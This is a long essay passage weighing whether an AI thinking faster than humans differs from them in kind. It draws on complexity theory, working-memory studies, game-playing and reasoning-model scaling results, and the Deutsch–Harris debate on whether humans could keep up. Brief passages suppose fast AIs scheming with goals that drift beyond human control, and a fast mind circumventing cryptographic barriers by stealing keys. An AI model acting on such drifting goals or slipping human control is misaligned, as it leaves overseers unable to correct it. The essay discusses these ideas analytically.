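Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, uses this result to argue against fears of superintelligence. He says that any mind, however clever, faces hard problems, and that the same barriers that frustrate people would also confine an AI. But this reassurance doesn't extend to the problems in the table's upper rows, which take n² or n³ steps. The fast mind can handle cases of these problems hundreds or thousands of times larger, and much useful work is of this kind.

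Aaronson writes that the gaps his field studies are usually "so vast that one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". He means differences in how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, so his remark doesn't support the critics who say that a large enough difference in speed is a difference in kind. A speed-up divides the time by the same number at every size, and complexity theorists deliberately ignore such factors. One of his examples is the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, which a million-fold speed-up wouldn't come close to closing.

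By their standard, a better method makes more of a difference in kind than a faster mind does. Suppose a slow mind knows a method that solves a problem in n² steps, while a mind a million times faster knows only one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. At n = 20, the fast mind wins easily. At n = 30, it is slightly behind. At n = 60, the slow mind needs 3,600 steps, while the fast mind needs as long as the slow mind would take for over a trillion steps. But the fast mind could use its extra time to look for the better method, and might find it first.

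New hardware can also change how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. Quantum computers can factor large numbers with manageable growth in steps, but nobody knows how to do this on an ordinary computer. An AI with a quantum computer could therefore have a larger advantage over a person with a pencil than any fixed speedup k would describe. The advantage would still be only practical, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one given enough time, and people can build quantum computers too.

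### What worst-case results leave out

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives several reasons why we can learn little about practical problems from complexity theory. Many of the theory's results concern the *worst case*, meaning the hardest examples of a problem, and methods that always find an optimal answer. People usually need only a good answer to an ordinary example.

The travelling salesman problem shows how much the method matters. The fast mind in the table could handle 19 cities if it tried every order. Using better methods, people have found the shortest route for cases with as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. The problem is still hard in the worst case, but a delivery company doesn't need to solve that case.

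Gwern adds that a small advantage at a task can have large effects in a contest. Suppose looking one move further ahead in a game takes ten times as much work. A million-fold speed-up then lets a player see only six moves further, but that might be enough to win nearly every game. In 2016, the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. Those ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94 percent in single games against him, and by Gwern's calculation it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

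A commenter on *Complexity No Bar to AI*, another writer's post recommending Gwern's essay, replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for average cases and approximate answers. Aaronson argues similarly. Almost all complexity theorists believe that some problems are hard on typical examples too, and modern cryptography depends on this. A mind that thought a million times faster probably couldn't read a well-encrypted message by brute force, because the sender could cancel the advantage by making the key about twenty bits longer.

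Adams would like to build barriers against AI out of such problems, but an attacker rarely has to solve the problem the designer had in mind. Gwern lists ways in which intelligence agencies have read encrypted messages without any mathematical breakthrough, such as stealing the keys or intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them. A fast mind would have plenty of time to look for similar workarounds.

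### How much a person can hold in mind

*Working memory* is what a person can keep in mind and use at one moment. Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested its limits in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a fertiliser might help wheat in wet soil but not in dry. In a three-way interaction, that pattern might hold for one variety of wheat but not another. A fourth variable, such as the date of planting, could change the pattern again.

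The researchers chose this task because people can't easily break it into smaller parts. The 30 participants were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this type of data. Each had to complete a written description so that it matched a set of bar graphs. Speed and accuracy fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The University of Queensland (2005) reports that participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" when working with four variables.

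Four related variables therefore seem to be about the most that people can process at once, even when they know the subject. Psychologists still debate what causes the limit. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that it applies more to the links between items than to the items themselves. When he tested people on lists of words, they often confused the right word with another from the same list but very rarely chose a word that hadn't been there. If he is right, the limit affects people's ability to keep track of how things relate, which is what explanations most need.

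Faster thinking wouldn't directly remove this limit. A person who can hold four variables would still hold four at k = 1,000,000. But people can work around it by grouping items into *chunks*. The digits 911007101123 are hard to remember as twelve separate items but much easier as 911, 007, 101 and 123. People can also break a task into steps and write down the results.

Notes would have helped with the five-way interaction. If each variable has two values, the graphs contain 32 bars. Someone could subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left. That number measures the interaction, and reaching it takes 31 subtractions of two numbers each. The same approach works for any rule that connects a limited number of yes-or-no variables, since people can always build the rule out of steps that combine two things at a time.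 For some rules, though, the number of steps roughly doubles with every extra variable, so a person whose notes make up for limited memory may still need an impractical amount of time.

Chunking also hides the relations between the things it combines. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads her speed from a dial has to keep track of one variable instead of three, but she can't see from the dial how her speed would change if the same trip took longer. To work that out, she has to unpack the chunk, which takes up some of the space it had saved.

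This may be more serious for inventing explanations than for learning them. A teacher can tell a student which chunks to form and in what order, but the person who first thinks of an explanation may have to notice that five things fit together before she knows what to write down. A mind that could hold fifty variables might immediately notice a connection that human researchers would need centuries of trying combinations to find. That would be a large gap in practice, but it would be a gap in range only if some explanation couldn't be reached through any sequence of chunks small enough for a person to hold. None of these experiments shows that such an explanation exists.

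### Finite memory as a ceiling

A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and nobody has infinite memory. He argues that human memory therefore limits which theories we can entertain, so a quantitative limit becomes "effectively a qualitative limit". He grants that AIs are also finite, though their limit may be higher.

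A rough calculation suggests what the limit might be on the length of an explanation a person could take in. Zheng and Meister estimated that human behaviour averages 10 bits per second. At that rate, a person who never slept would take in about 25 billion bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes, in eighty years. If the shortest version of an explanation were longer than that, nobody could read it in a lifetime at that rate. Good explanations are usually much shorter than the facts they account for, but perhaps a complete account of a living cell, for instance, would have no short version.

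Extra time can make up for some missing memory because, as Šekrst and Skansi point out, space can be reused, unlike time. Someone with one sheet of paper can work out an intermediate result, use it, erase it, and derive it again later if she needs it. This takes longer but requires no more paper. There is a limit to how much extra time can help, however. A machine with a fixed memory has only so many possible states, and if it runs long enough with no new input, it must return to one of them and start repeating itself. So a mind with too little memory might never solve a problem that a slow mind with enough memory would eventually solve.

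Of the routes considered so far, fixed memory is the most plausible source of a real difference in range. Deutsch's claim is consistent with this limit because it is about what people could understand with more memory than they have. The decimal system is universal in the same sense. Nobody will ever write out a number with 10<sup>100</sup> digits, but the system has no largest number, and anyone with more paper can write a larger one. It is harder to say whether a person who relies on external memory understands what is in it.

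### Working through a program by hand

Computational universality seems to show that people could match any faster or better mind just by taking longer. As Bostrom grants, a person with enough time and scrap paper could carry out the steps of any AI's program by hand. If taking longer were always enough, every difference in quality would reduce to a difference in speed.

Suppose an AI solves a problem in 10<sup>15</sup> steps. A computer doing ten billion steps per second would finish in about 28 hours. A person doing one step per second, without sleep, would need about 32 million years. Even if she lived long enough to finish, she might have no idea what the answer meant.

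The philosopher John Searle made this problem famous with a thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the symbols that come in. The replies are excellent, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many of his critics answer that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. This dispute doesn't affect the hand-execution argument, because on either view the person following the rules doesn't understand.

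Deutsch makes the argument more carefully in *The Beginning of Infinity*. If people lack only the speed and memory to understand something, he writes, computers can help them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Another commenter in the same discussion replies that Einstein's pencil worked because the important results ended up back in his brain, where he could reason further with them. If they had stayed on the paper, the understanding would have belonged to Einstein and the pencil together. Gwern makes the same objection by imagining an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant could perhaps work out human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and nothing in an ant prepares it to use them well.

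She therefore understands only what she can get back into her head. Suppose most of the 10<sup>15</sup> steps were a search through dead ends, and the result is a fifty-page proof. She could ignore the 32 million years of working, read the proof in a month and understand the theorem as well as the AI does. But if the program produced Chinese conversation using rules that didn't include the meaning of any symbol, she could carry out every step and learn no Chinese. In general, executing a program is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding what it does. To show that humans have the same range as AIs, one would have to show that everything an AI understands can be put into a form humans can study and understand, like the proof. Computational universality doesn't show this, and Deutsch relies on his separate claim that people are universal explainers.

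Some replies to Searle suggest another way a difference in quantity might produce a difference in kind. Aaronson describes an imaginary program that is only a giant table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation. It could pass for a person, but few people would say it understood anything. The table wouldn't fit in the observable universe. A program small enough to exist would have to produce its replies some other way, and Searle's critics say this would require something like concepts and reasoning. If they are right, understanding depends partly on how much a program achieves with limited resources.

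Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. Even if true, it doesn't support the view that *speed* changes the kind of mind, because the compact program has the same concepts whether it runs at ten billion steps per second or at one. The slower program would probably impress people less, though, because speed affects how people judge minds. Šekrst and Skansi suspect that we would more readily credit a computer with intelligence for a fast answer that used a vast amount of memory than for a brilliant one that took a very long time.

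### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that the quality of a mind depends on more than its speed. He called a mind that merely thinks faster than a human "weakly superhuman", and thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than added speed. He had readers imagine a dog whose mind had been sped up enormously, and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

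Most people will answer no. At k = 1,000, Deutsch's dog in the bush would shake itself a thousand times faster and still not think of backing further in. Speed multiplies the rate at which a mind does what it already does, so if the dog creates no explanations at normal speed, it would still create none at a thousand times that speed.

Speed alone doesn't generally turn one kind of mind into another. Vinge expects strongly superhuman minds to differ from us in something like the way we differ from dogs. If they did, a person sped up a million times still couldn't follow them. The comparison with dogs shows that there is at least one difference in kind between minds, which Deutsch accepts, but it doesn't show that the superhuman minds Vinge expects are possible.

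If humans are universal explainers, extra time can help them in a way it can't help a dog. A dog has a fixed set of inborn programs, and extra time only lets it run them more often. A person can notice that an idea has failed, guess at a new one, and invent new concepts and notations when the old ones don't work. If this process has no limit, a person given a thousand extra years could keep finding new explanations, and a million years could take her further. A faster mind's only advantage over her would then be speed. If humans aren't universal explainers, they may be more like the dog than they suppose, and extra time may eventually only let them repeat thoughts from a wider but still limited set.

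Gwern mocks any attempt to settle the question by computation alone. In his parable, two worms with 302 neurons each debate whether a larger creature could outdo them. The sceptical worm argues that worms are universal computers, so they could compute anything the larger creature could. A developer then buys the farm and paves over their compost heap. The claim that humans could match any AI by executing its program by hand has the same form as the worm's argument and fails for the same reason. Deutsch can avoid the comparison only by distinguishing explaining from computing.

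But a thousand years without a new insight wouldn't prove that a mind was like the dog's. On Deutsch's account, people were already universal explainers during the long prehistoric stasis. One of those societies, run a thousand times faster, would probably just have repeated its customs faster. An observer who looked only at the results could not have told those people apart from creatures unable to explain anything.

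## Tests of more thinking time against better thinking

Nobody can speed up a human mind, but researchers can give a thinker more time. A player with ten hours can do as much thinking as a player with k = 10 who has one hour, if neither has to wait for anything else. Varying thinking time is therefore a rough substitute for varying speed, and it can show how much extra time a worse thinker needs to match a better one. But the machines in these experiments are not accelerated humans. A chess engine uses extra time to examine more positions, and a language model uses it to write more text.

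### Chess

Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64 percent, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured how a neural-network chess engine improved as it ran more searches before each move. When it simply played the network's first suggestion, its rating was 1,658. With 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less on a consumer graphics card, its rating was 3,251. Most of the gain came early, and the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points, enough to score about 69 percent against the same engine with a tenth of the searches.

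The engine's developer also trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one:

| Searches per move | Full network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

Even with ten times as many searches, the smaller network is 241 points behind the full one. If it kept gaining 176 points from every tenfold increase, it would need about 2.3 million searches to match the full network with 10,000. The real number is probably higher, because the gains tend to shrink as the search gets deeper. But a smaller network should finish each search faster, so the ratio in time would be lower than the 230 to 1 ratio in searches.

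Human players also benefit from more time, but it is harder to say by how much. In blitz chess, each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game, while in classical chess each often has an hour or more. Ratings don't measure the benefit of the extra time, because both players in a fast game are short of time and a rating only compares them with each other. According to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), the quality of players' decisions under time pressure drops most in complex positions, so they tend to choose safer moves.

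*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) used more detailed data from professional games in which each player had at least two hours. The data include the time spent on every move and a rating of the move's quality by the engine Stockfish. A simple comparison of quick and slow moves can't show how much extra time helps, because players choose how long to think and presumably think longest about the hardest positions. Slow moves could therefore be worse on average even if the extra time improved every one of them.

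### Hex

The most careful measurement of the trade-off comes from Hex, a simpler game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because he could make it harder just by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 neural networks by AlphaZero's method of self-play, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. He then varied how many positions some of the 9×9 snapshots examined before each move, from 1 to 512.

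Training and thinking could be traded for each other at a steady rate. An agent trained with a tenth of the computing power played equally well if it used about fifteen times as much for thinking. Jones had expected thinking to need much less computing power than training. He later reasoned that an agent thinking during a game has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare it for all of them.

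The rate compounds, so an agent with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much thinking. Jones's longest search was 512 times his shortest, so he tested the trade-off only for training differences of up to about 200 times. It might not hold far beyond that. Each snapshot's strength followed an S-shaped curve as thinking time increased, so extra thinking eventually brought little improvement.

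Jones also found that an agent with twice the computing power of its opponent won about two thirds of the time. He noticed that a simple game gives the same result. Each player draws random numbers, the one with more computing power draws more of them, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two times in three, and one with a thousand times as many wins 99.9 percent of the time. Jones called the similarity "serendipity" on the evidence so far, but it suggests that the agents might all pick from the same pool of strategies, with agents that have more computing power picking more often.

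In that simple game, a qualitative gap would mean the two players drew from different pools. If one drew numbers between 0 and 100 and the other between 0 and 110, each of the second player's draws would have about a one in eleven chance of being a number the first could never beat. Jones found nothing like this. He had wondered whether strength would jump at some point, perhaps because the agents had hit on a key insight, but it rose smoothly.

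However, Hex isn't a good place to look for such a gap. A 9×9 board has at most about 4 × 10<sup>38</sup> arrangements of tokens, so a program that searched every continuation to the end would play perfectly without training. Any program that can follow the rules could therefore solve every Hex problem given enough time, and the agents could differ only in how long they would take.

Later work mostly supports Jones. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a smooth formula to his results for one small network, where only the amount of search during play varied. The formula correctly predicted strength at longer searches from strength at shorter ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar growth in Connect Four and Pentago, though their result concerns computing power spent on training. All of these results come from small board games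 with fixed rules and a clear winner.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models can also work longer on a question by writing out more reasoning before they answer. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, gives an early example. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4 percent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the company's earlier GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent. But o1 was about 30 times slower and nearly six times more expensive.

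OpenAI had designed o1 to reason step by step, so the two models differed in how they used their thinking time as well as in how much they had. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a thirtyfold increase in thinking time. GPT-4o might have gained very little from writing thirty times as much.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) separates the two factors better, using language models that answer questions about sound recordings. Before any training in how to reason, a model got much worse when it reasoned for longer. After ordinary training on whether its answers were correct, results were erratic and longer reasoning had no clear benefit. When the researchers rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 percent. A version that also penalised wasted words did slightly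 better, at 77.1 percent, with reasoning only 35 to 40 tokens long. Longer reasoning could therefore hurt or help, depending on how well the model reasoned.

Models trained extensively to reason can also do worse when they think for longer. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then several irrelevant statements about probability, and finally a question about how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent when the researchers asked for long reasoning. Its reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

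The researchers also let the models decide how much to write. They sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest. This is weaker evidence that writing more reduces accuracy, because a model may write more when it is already confused. The results for Opus 4 avoid that problem because the researchers chose the length of its answers.

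Gema and colleagues don't show that long reasoning is usually harmful. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned, and OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning on a version of the fruit question that used computer code as a distraction. The models tested were those of mid-2025, and later ones may handle such questions better. In another task, the models had to predict a number from several facts, some of them misleading. Longer reasoning led some models to rely on the misleading facts, but a little more data, in the form of a few solved examples, largely fixed this.

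### AI agents and human researchers

In November 2024, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, a test made up of seven machine-learning research tasks, such as writing faster code for a graphics chip. METR compared human experts with AI agents at the same total time budgets of 2, 8 and 32 hours.

Stanford HAI reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the human experts with a two-hour budget, but half as high with a 32-hour budget. The scores measure how good a solution was, not how long it took, so a score four times as high doesn't mean that k was four. But the agents could write and test code much faster than a person can, so they probably made far more attempts in 32 hours than the humans did. They still lost, which suggests that the humans gained more from each additional hour.

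The 32 hours can be split into separate attempts. When Google later ran the test on its own models, it followed METR's method and gave them 16 attempts of two hours each. On most tasks only the best attempt counted, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). This is rather like taking sixteen draws in the random-number game. More attempts raise the chance of a good result, but no number of two-hour attempts will produce an idea that takes ten hours to develop. The test is therefore weak evidence of what an agent could do if it kept building on its own work for 32 hours.

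Google's results from November 2025 show what a better model can do in the same time. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was still well below the level at which Google would suspect that a model could automate the work of its AI researchers.

The following year's survey, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), still found human experts ahead on some broader tests. On complete research tasks, the best agents scored roughly half as high as experts with PhDs. On one of these, PaperArena, the best agent answered 38.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 83.5 percent for the experts. AI systems have improved quickly since then, and a score at a single budget can't show whether more time would have closed the gap.

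Newer agents can work on one problem for much longer than two hours. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records its plans and results in shared files so that it can pick up where it left off. It spent 23 hours improving a program that detects insults in online comments. The program initially ranked an insult above a harmless comment 90.3 percent of the time, and this rose to 98.2 percent after 74 rounds of experiments, 18 of which set a new best score. This is a single demonstration that the developers chose to show. The agent also selected its best version using the same test data that produced the final score, so that score may be slightly too high.

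*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) varied the time limit across a set of machine-learning tasks. The agent's results improved steadily as the limit grew. Its score after a given number of hours also depended on how long it expected to have in total, although the instructions were otherwise almost identical. The researchers infer that it explored more or less widely depending on the deadline. If so, stopping a long run early isn't a fair way to find out what the agent could have done with less time.

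How much an agent achieves can also depend on whether it has one particular idea. *1GC-7RC* (2026) set coding agents seven research challenges, each limited to a single graphics card. The agents reliably produced working solutions by the obvious methods, but in five of the seven, the winner owed its lead to a single non-obvious trick that no other agent found. Each of the five tricks came from a different agent, so the results weren't simply due to one superior system. The other agents might have found the same tricks with more attempts, but the test had too few repeated runs to tell how long that would take.

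### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good subject for such tests because nobody has to wait for an experiment and a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced one on 1 September, with 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise, all unsolved in August 2026. To resolve a conjecture, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

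In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, in 15 and 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

The same budget in dollars allowed Sol more thinking than Astra. Each Astra token cost about twice as much, so Sol could write roughly twice as much for its $300, and it still resolved nothing. Astra's prices were not yet public during the test, and the researchers at first charged it at Sol's prices. They corrected this afterwards by excluding a third conjecture, which Astra had resolved at a true cost of $405. But while Astra worked, its tools overstated its remaining budget, and it might have paced itself differently with the correct figure.

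Two successes against none is also a narrow margin. If Astra and Sol were equally good, Astra would get both successes by chance about a quarter of the time. Astra's further attempts are better evidence that it wasn't just lucky. Adamczewski and Bloom report them separately from the benchmark score because the budgets and set-ups varied and the other models didn't get the same extra attempts.

| Conjecture | Attempts in which Astra resolved it | Cost of each success |
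|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first two are the ones Astra resolved in the benchmark run. It succeeded on every attempt, always for less than $300, while the other four models each tried both problems once and failed. On those two problems, Astra seems to have had an advantage that didn't come from a larger budget.

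The other three show that extra effort also helps. Conjecture 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős believed that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. One of its two successful attempts took 84 hours, longer than the benchmark would have allowed.

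But the returns diminished quickly. The researchers spent over $220,000 across all attempts, about eleven times the cost of Astra's benchmark run, and the number of resolved conjectures rose from two to five. For 56 of the other 63 conjectures, Astra completed two to five attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

### Plateaus and limits of range

The 172 failures may mean that the remaining conjectures were beyond Astra, but probably not that they were all beyond AI in general, since at least twelve of them were solved within two months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many of them came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

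The first conclusion is harder to assess. Astra and the older models may just have needed far more thinking than their budgets allowed, like the student who would need four hundred years to learn quantum computing. The test shows only that doubling the amount of text wasn't enough to make up for the difference between Sol and Astra. Nobody gave Sol a thousand times its budget, so we don't know whether it could eventually have resolved the two conjectures that Astra did.

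Researchers sometimes run a model until extra attempts stop helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on an earlier set of very hard problems with known answers. New solutions became so rare that Epoch AI ruled out a "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 would solve if it had 100 more chances. It estimated that even the combined total from these runs and many by other models would level off below 70 percent. Newer models have since gone well past that level, so the plateau was a limit of the models at the time.

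Of the results here, such a plateau comes closest to showing a limit on what a particular system can do. But each run started from scratch, so the hundredth could not build on anything learned in the first ninety-nine. A person who had to start calculus over every morning, with no memory of the day before, would also reach a plateau. Deutsch's claim is about a mind with unlimited memory and time, and separate attempts provide neither.

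Even a single very long run would differ from a person's years of study, because a model can take notes as it works but its network normally doesn't change during the run. Someone who studies a subject for forty years changes as she learns, and by the end she may easily think thoughts she couldn't have followed at the start. If a model with a fixed network stopped improving after a month, that wouldn't show that a person, or a machine that kept learning, would stop too.

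These tests can therefore estimate roughly how much extra thinking time makes up for lower-quality thinking, for particular systems on particular kinds of problem. In Hex the extra time needed was small and steady. On the Erdős problems it was more than a factor of two, and nobody knows how much more. Nobody has measured it for a human mind running at high speed, and the evidence on humans covers very short periods. The longest time limit in METR's comparison was 32 hours, which a mind with k = 1,000 would get through in under two minutes.

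## Whether humans could keep up with a faster mind

Deutsch thinks people could keep up with a faster AI by learning from it as it went along, a view he defended in a December 2015 conversation with the podcaster and neuroscientist Sam Harris. Deutsch had compared AIs to wayward teenagers, whose ideas differ from their parents'. Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, asked him to suppose that the teenagers were no more intelligent than their parents but thought a million times faster. In a week of scheming, they would do 20,000 years of thinking, and their goals could drift far from ours.

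Deutsch answered that a difference in speed "has to be judged relative to the available hardware". Before the fast minds had done 20,000 years of thinking, they would have done only one. He assumed that they would begin in our culture, share our values and want to take us along. If they were only five years ahead, we could adopt their ideas where these were better than ours, and persuade them of ours where they weren't.

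Harris objected that all of this could happen in minutes or hours. Deutsch replied that the technology to make it happen over years would exist before the technology to make it happen over minutes. He said the earlier technology would be "brain add-on technology", which people could use too.

This reply contains three assumptions, any of which could be false on its own:

- The machines' lead grows slowly in calendar time.
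- People can absorb new ideas about as fast as the machines produce them.
- Augmentation (adding speed or memory to a human mind) arrives before fast AI, or together with it.

### How quickly the lead grows

At a million times human speed, a machine does a year of thinking in 32 seconds. Deutsch is right that at some moment it would be only one year ahead, but two minutes later it would be five years ahead. Persuading it would also be difficult, because if a person took one minute to answer an argument, the wait would seem like almost two years to the machine, which might have changed its mind several times by then.

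Deutsch's argument therefore requires AI's thinking speed to rise gradually. Suppose a machine thinks twice as fast as a human in its first year and its speed doubles every year after that.

| Year | Speed-up factor (k) | Lead at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years |
| 3 | 8 | 11 years |
| 5 | 32 | 57 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,036 years |

Even with this fairly slow start, the machine's lead passes five years after only about two years. Those two years could be valuable, since people could use them to learn what the machine had found and argue with it about its aims. But anyone who waited until the fifth year to begin would be more than a working lifetime behind.

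The lead could also grow suddenly, because a company with one fast system and enough chips can run many copies at once. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports OpenAI's account that roughly 10,000 agents, working in parallel, reached a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours. That adds up to about a hundred years of agent time. Many agents presumably repeated each other's work, so the figure overstates how far ahead of human mathematicians they got, but nobody had a chance to learn from their work after the first year of agent time.

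Deutsch also told Harris that if the machines' ideas diverged from ours, the reason could only be hardware. This can't be right if it means that minds with similar hardware don't develop different ideas. Groups of people with similar brains will develop different customs when isolated for long enough, and Deutsch said a moment later that people 20,000 years from now will presumably have values alien to ours. He may have meant that minds in constant contact can correct each other, so that only a difference in speed could break the contact, but Harris had assumed such a difference.

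### The order of inventions

Harris next objected that superhuman AI might arrive before people could connect their brains to it. Building the AI might be easier than working out how the brain encodes thoughts, which people would need to know to make the connection. They might even need a superintelligent AI to tell them how to do it, and by then the AI might have goals slightly different from theirs and be beyond their control.

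Deutsch found this "a bit implausible", given how fast one thing would have to happen relative to another, but he accepted it for the sake of argument and moved on to whether different values would be so bad. He didn't explain why implants should come first. Earlier in the conversation he had said only that the technology behind better computers would also make better brain implants "in the long run".

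His claim about range requires only that people can eventually extend their speed and memory, but to keep up, they would have to do so soon enough. Suppose machines with k = 1,000 arrive in 2040 and implants that give people the same speed arrive in 2070. Humans and machines would have had the same range throughout, but the machines would have done the equivalent of 30,000 years of human thinking before the implants arrived.

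Deutsch left out the qualification when he spoke to Patel several years later. He said that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that computer to make our own thinking just as fast. This skips the hardest part, which is connecting the computer to the brain. A fast AI runs on its own processors, and its builders don't need to know how neurons store an idea. An implant that sped up a person's thinking would have to exchange half-finished thoughts with their neurons, in a form the neurons could use.

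### What brain implants do

Existing brain–computer interfaces have the more modest purpose of helping people, mostly those who cannot move or speak because of illness or injury. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a woman with motor neurone disease who could no longer speak intelligibly. Electrodes in her brain recorded signals as she tried to say words, and a computer turned these into text at 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in normal speech. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got about one word in four wrong.

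Implants that restore speech greatly help people who can't speak, but they don't make anyone think faster. A perfect one would let its user talk as fast as other people again. These implants are also still rare, and most people who have them are volunteers in medical trials.

A higher-bandwidth connection between brain and computer wouldn't necessarily help much either. Zheng and Meister estimated that people act on only about 10 bits per second, although their senses collect around a billion. If the brain's own processing is the slow part, extra electrodes would mostly deliver information it can't use. Keeping up with a faster mind would require speeding up deliberate thought, so the problem remains even if, as Sauerbrei objects, the estimate ignores the brain's unconscious control of the body.

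Amdahl's law also applies to a partly augmented brain. Suppose an implant does nine tenths of a person's thinking instantly, while her neurons do the remaining tenth at their usual pace. She would think ten times faster. To keep up with a mind at k = 1,000, she would have to move at least 99.9 percent of her thinking onto the faster hardware. She would then be a fast artificial mind herself, close to one of Bostrom's brain emulations, and people who declined to do the same would still think too slowly to keep up.

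More broadly, Deutsch argues that people have been augmenting themselves for thousands of years. He reminded Harris that writing extends memory, and that language lets several people work on a problem together faster than any of them could alone. He could add that nobody had to decode the brain to invent either. But these aids work through the eyes, ears and hands, only as fast as people read and talk. They also help an AI at least as much as they help us, since it can read everything we have written.

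### Learning compared with discovering

People may be able to keep up with a machine that thinks faster than they do, because learning an idea usually takes much less time than discovering it. For example, a person can follow a proof without repeating the failed attempts that came before it.

Deutsch gave Harris an example from his own life. As a young researcher, he began describing to the physicist Richard Feynman a simple quantum algorithm that had taken him many months to develop. After two or three sentences, Feynman told him to stop, went to the blackboard and worked out the rest. Deutsch roughly estimated that Feynman had reproduced a few months of work, though he found it hard to judge how much his opening remarks had given away. Most people would need longer than Feynman, whom Deutsch named as the cleverest person who has ever lived.

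As a more ordinary case, suppose a student can learn in one year the calculus that took its discoverers twenty years to develop. She could then keep up with a mind at k = 20, despite thinking only a twentieth as fast. In the example where the speed doubles every year, she would start to fall behind in the fifth year. By the end of the tenth, she would have a backlog of nearly 1,900 years of the machine's work.

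People could keep up with a faster mind by dividing its discoveries among themselves. If a hundred students each took a different subject, together they could follow a mind that produced about a hundred times as much as one student could learn. No student would understand everything, but people already divide up human discoveries this way, and no scientist understands all of them. This fails if the ideas depend on each other so closely that a person has to learn all of them to understand any.

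### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

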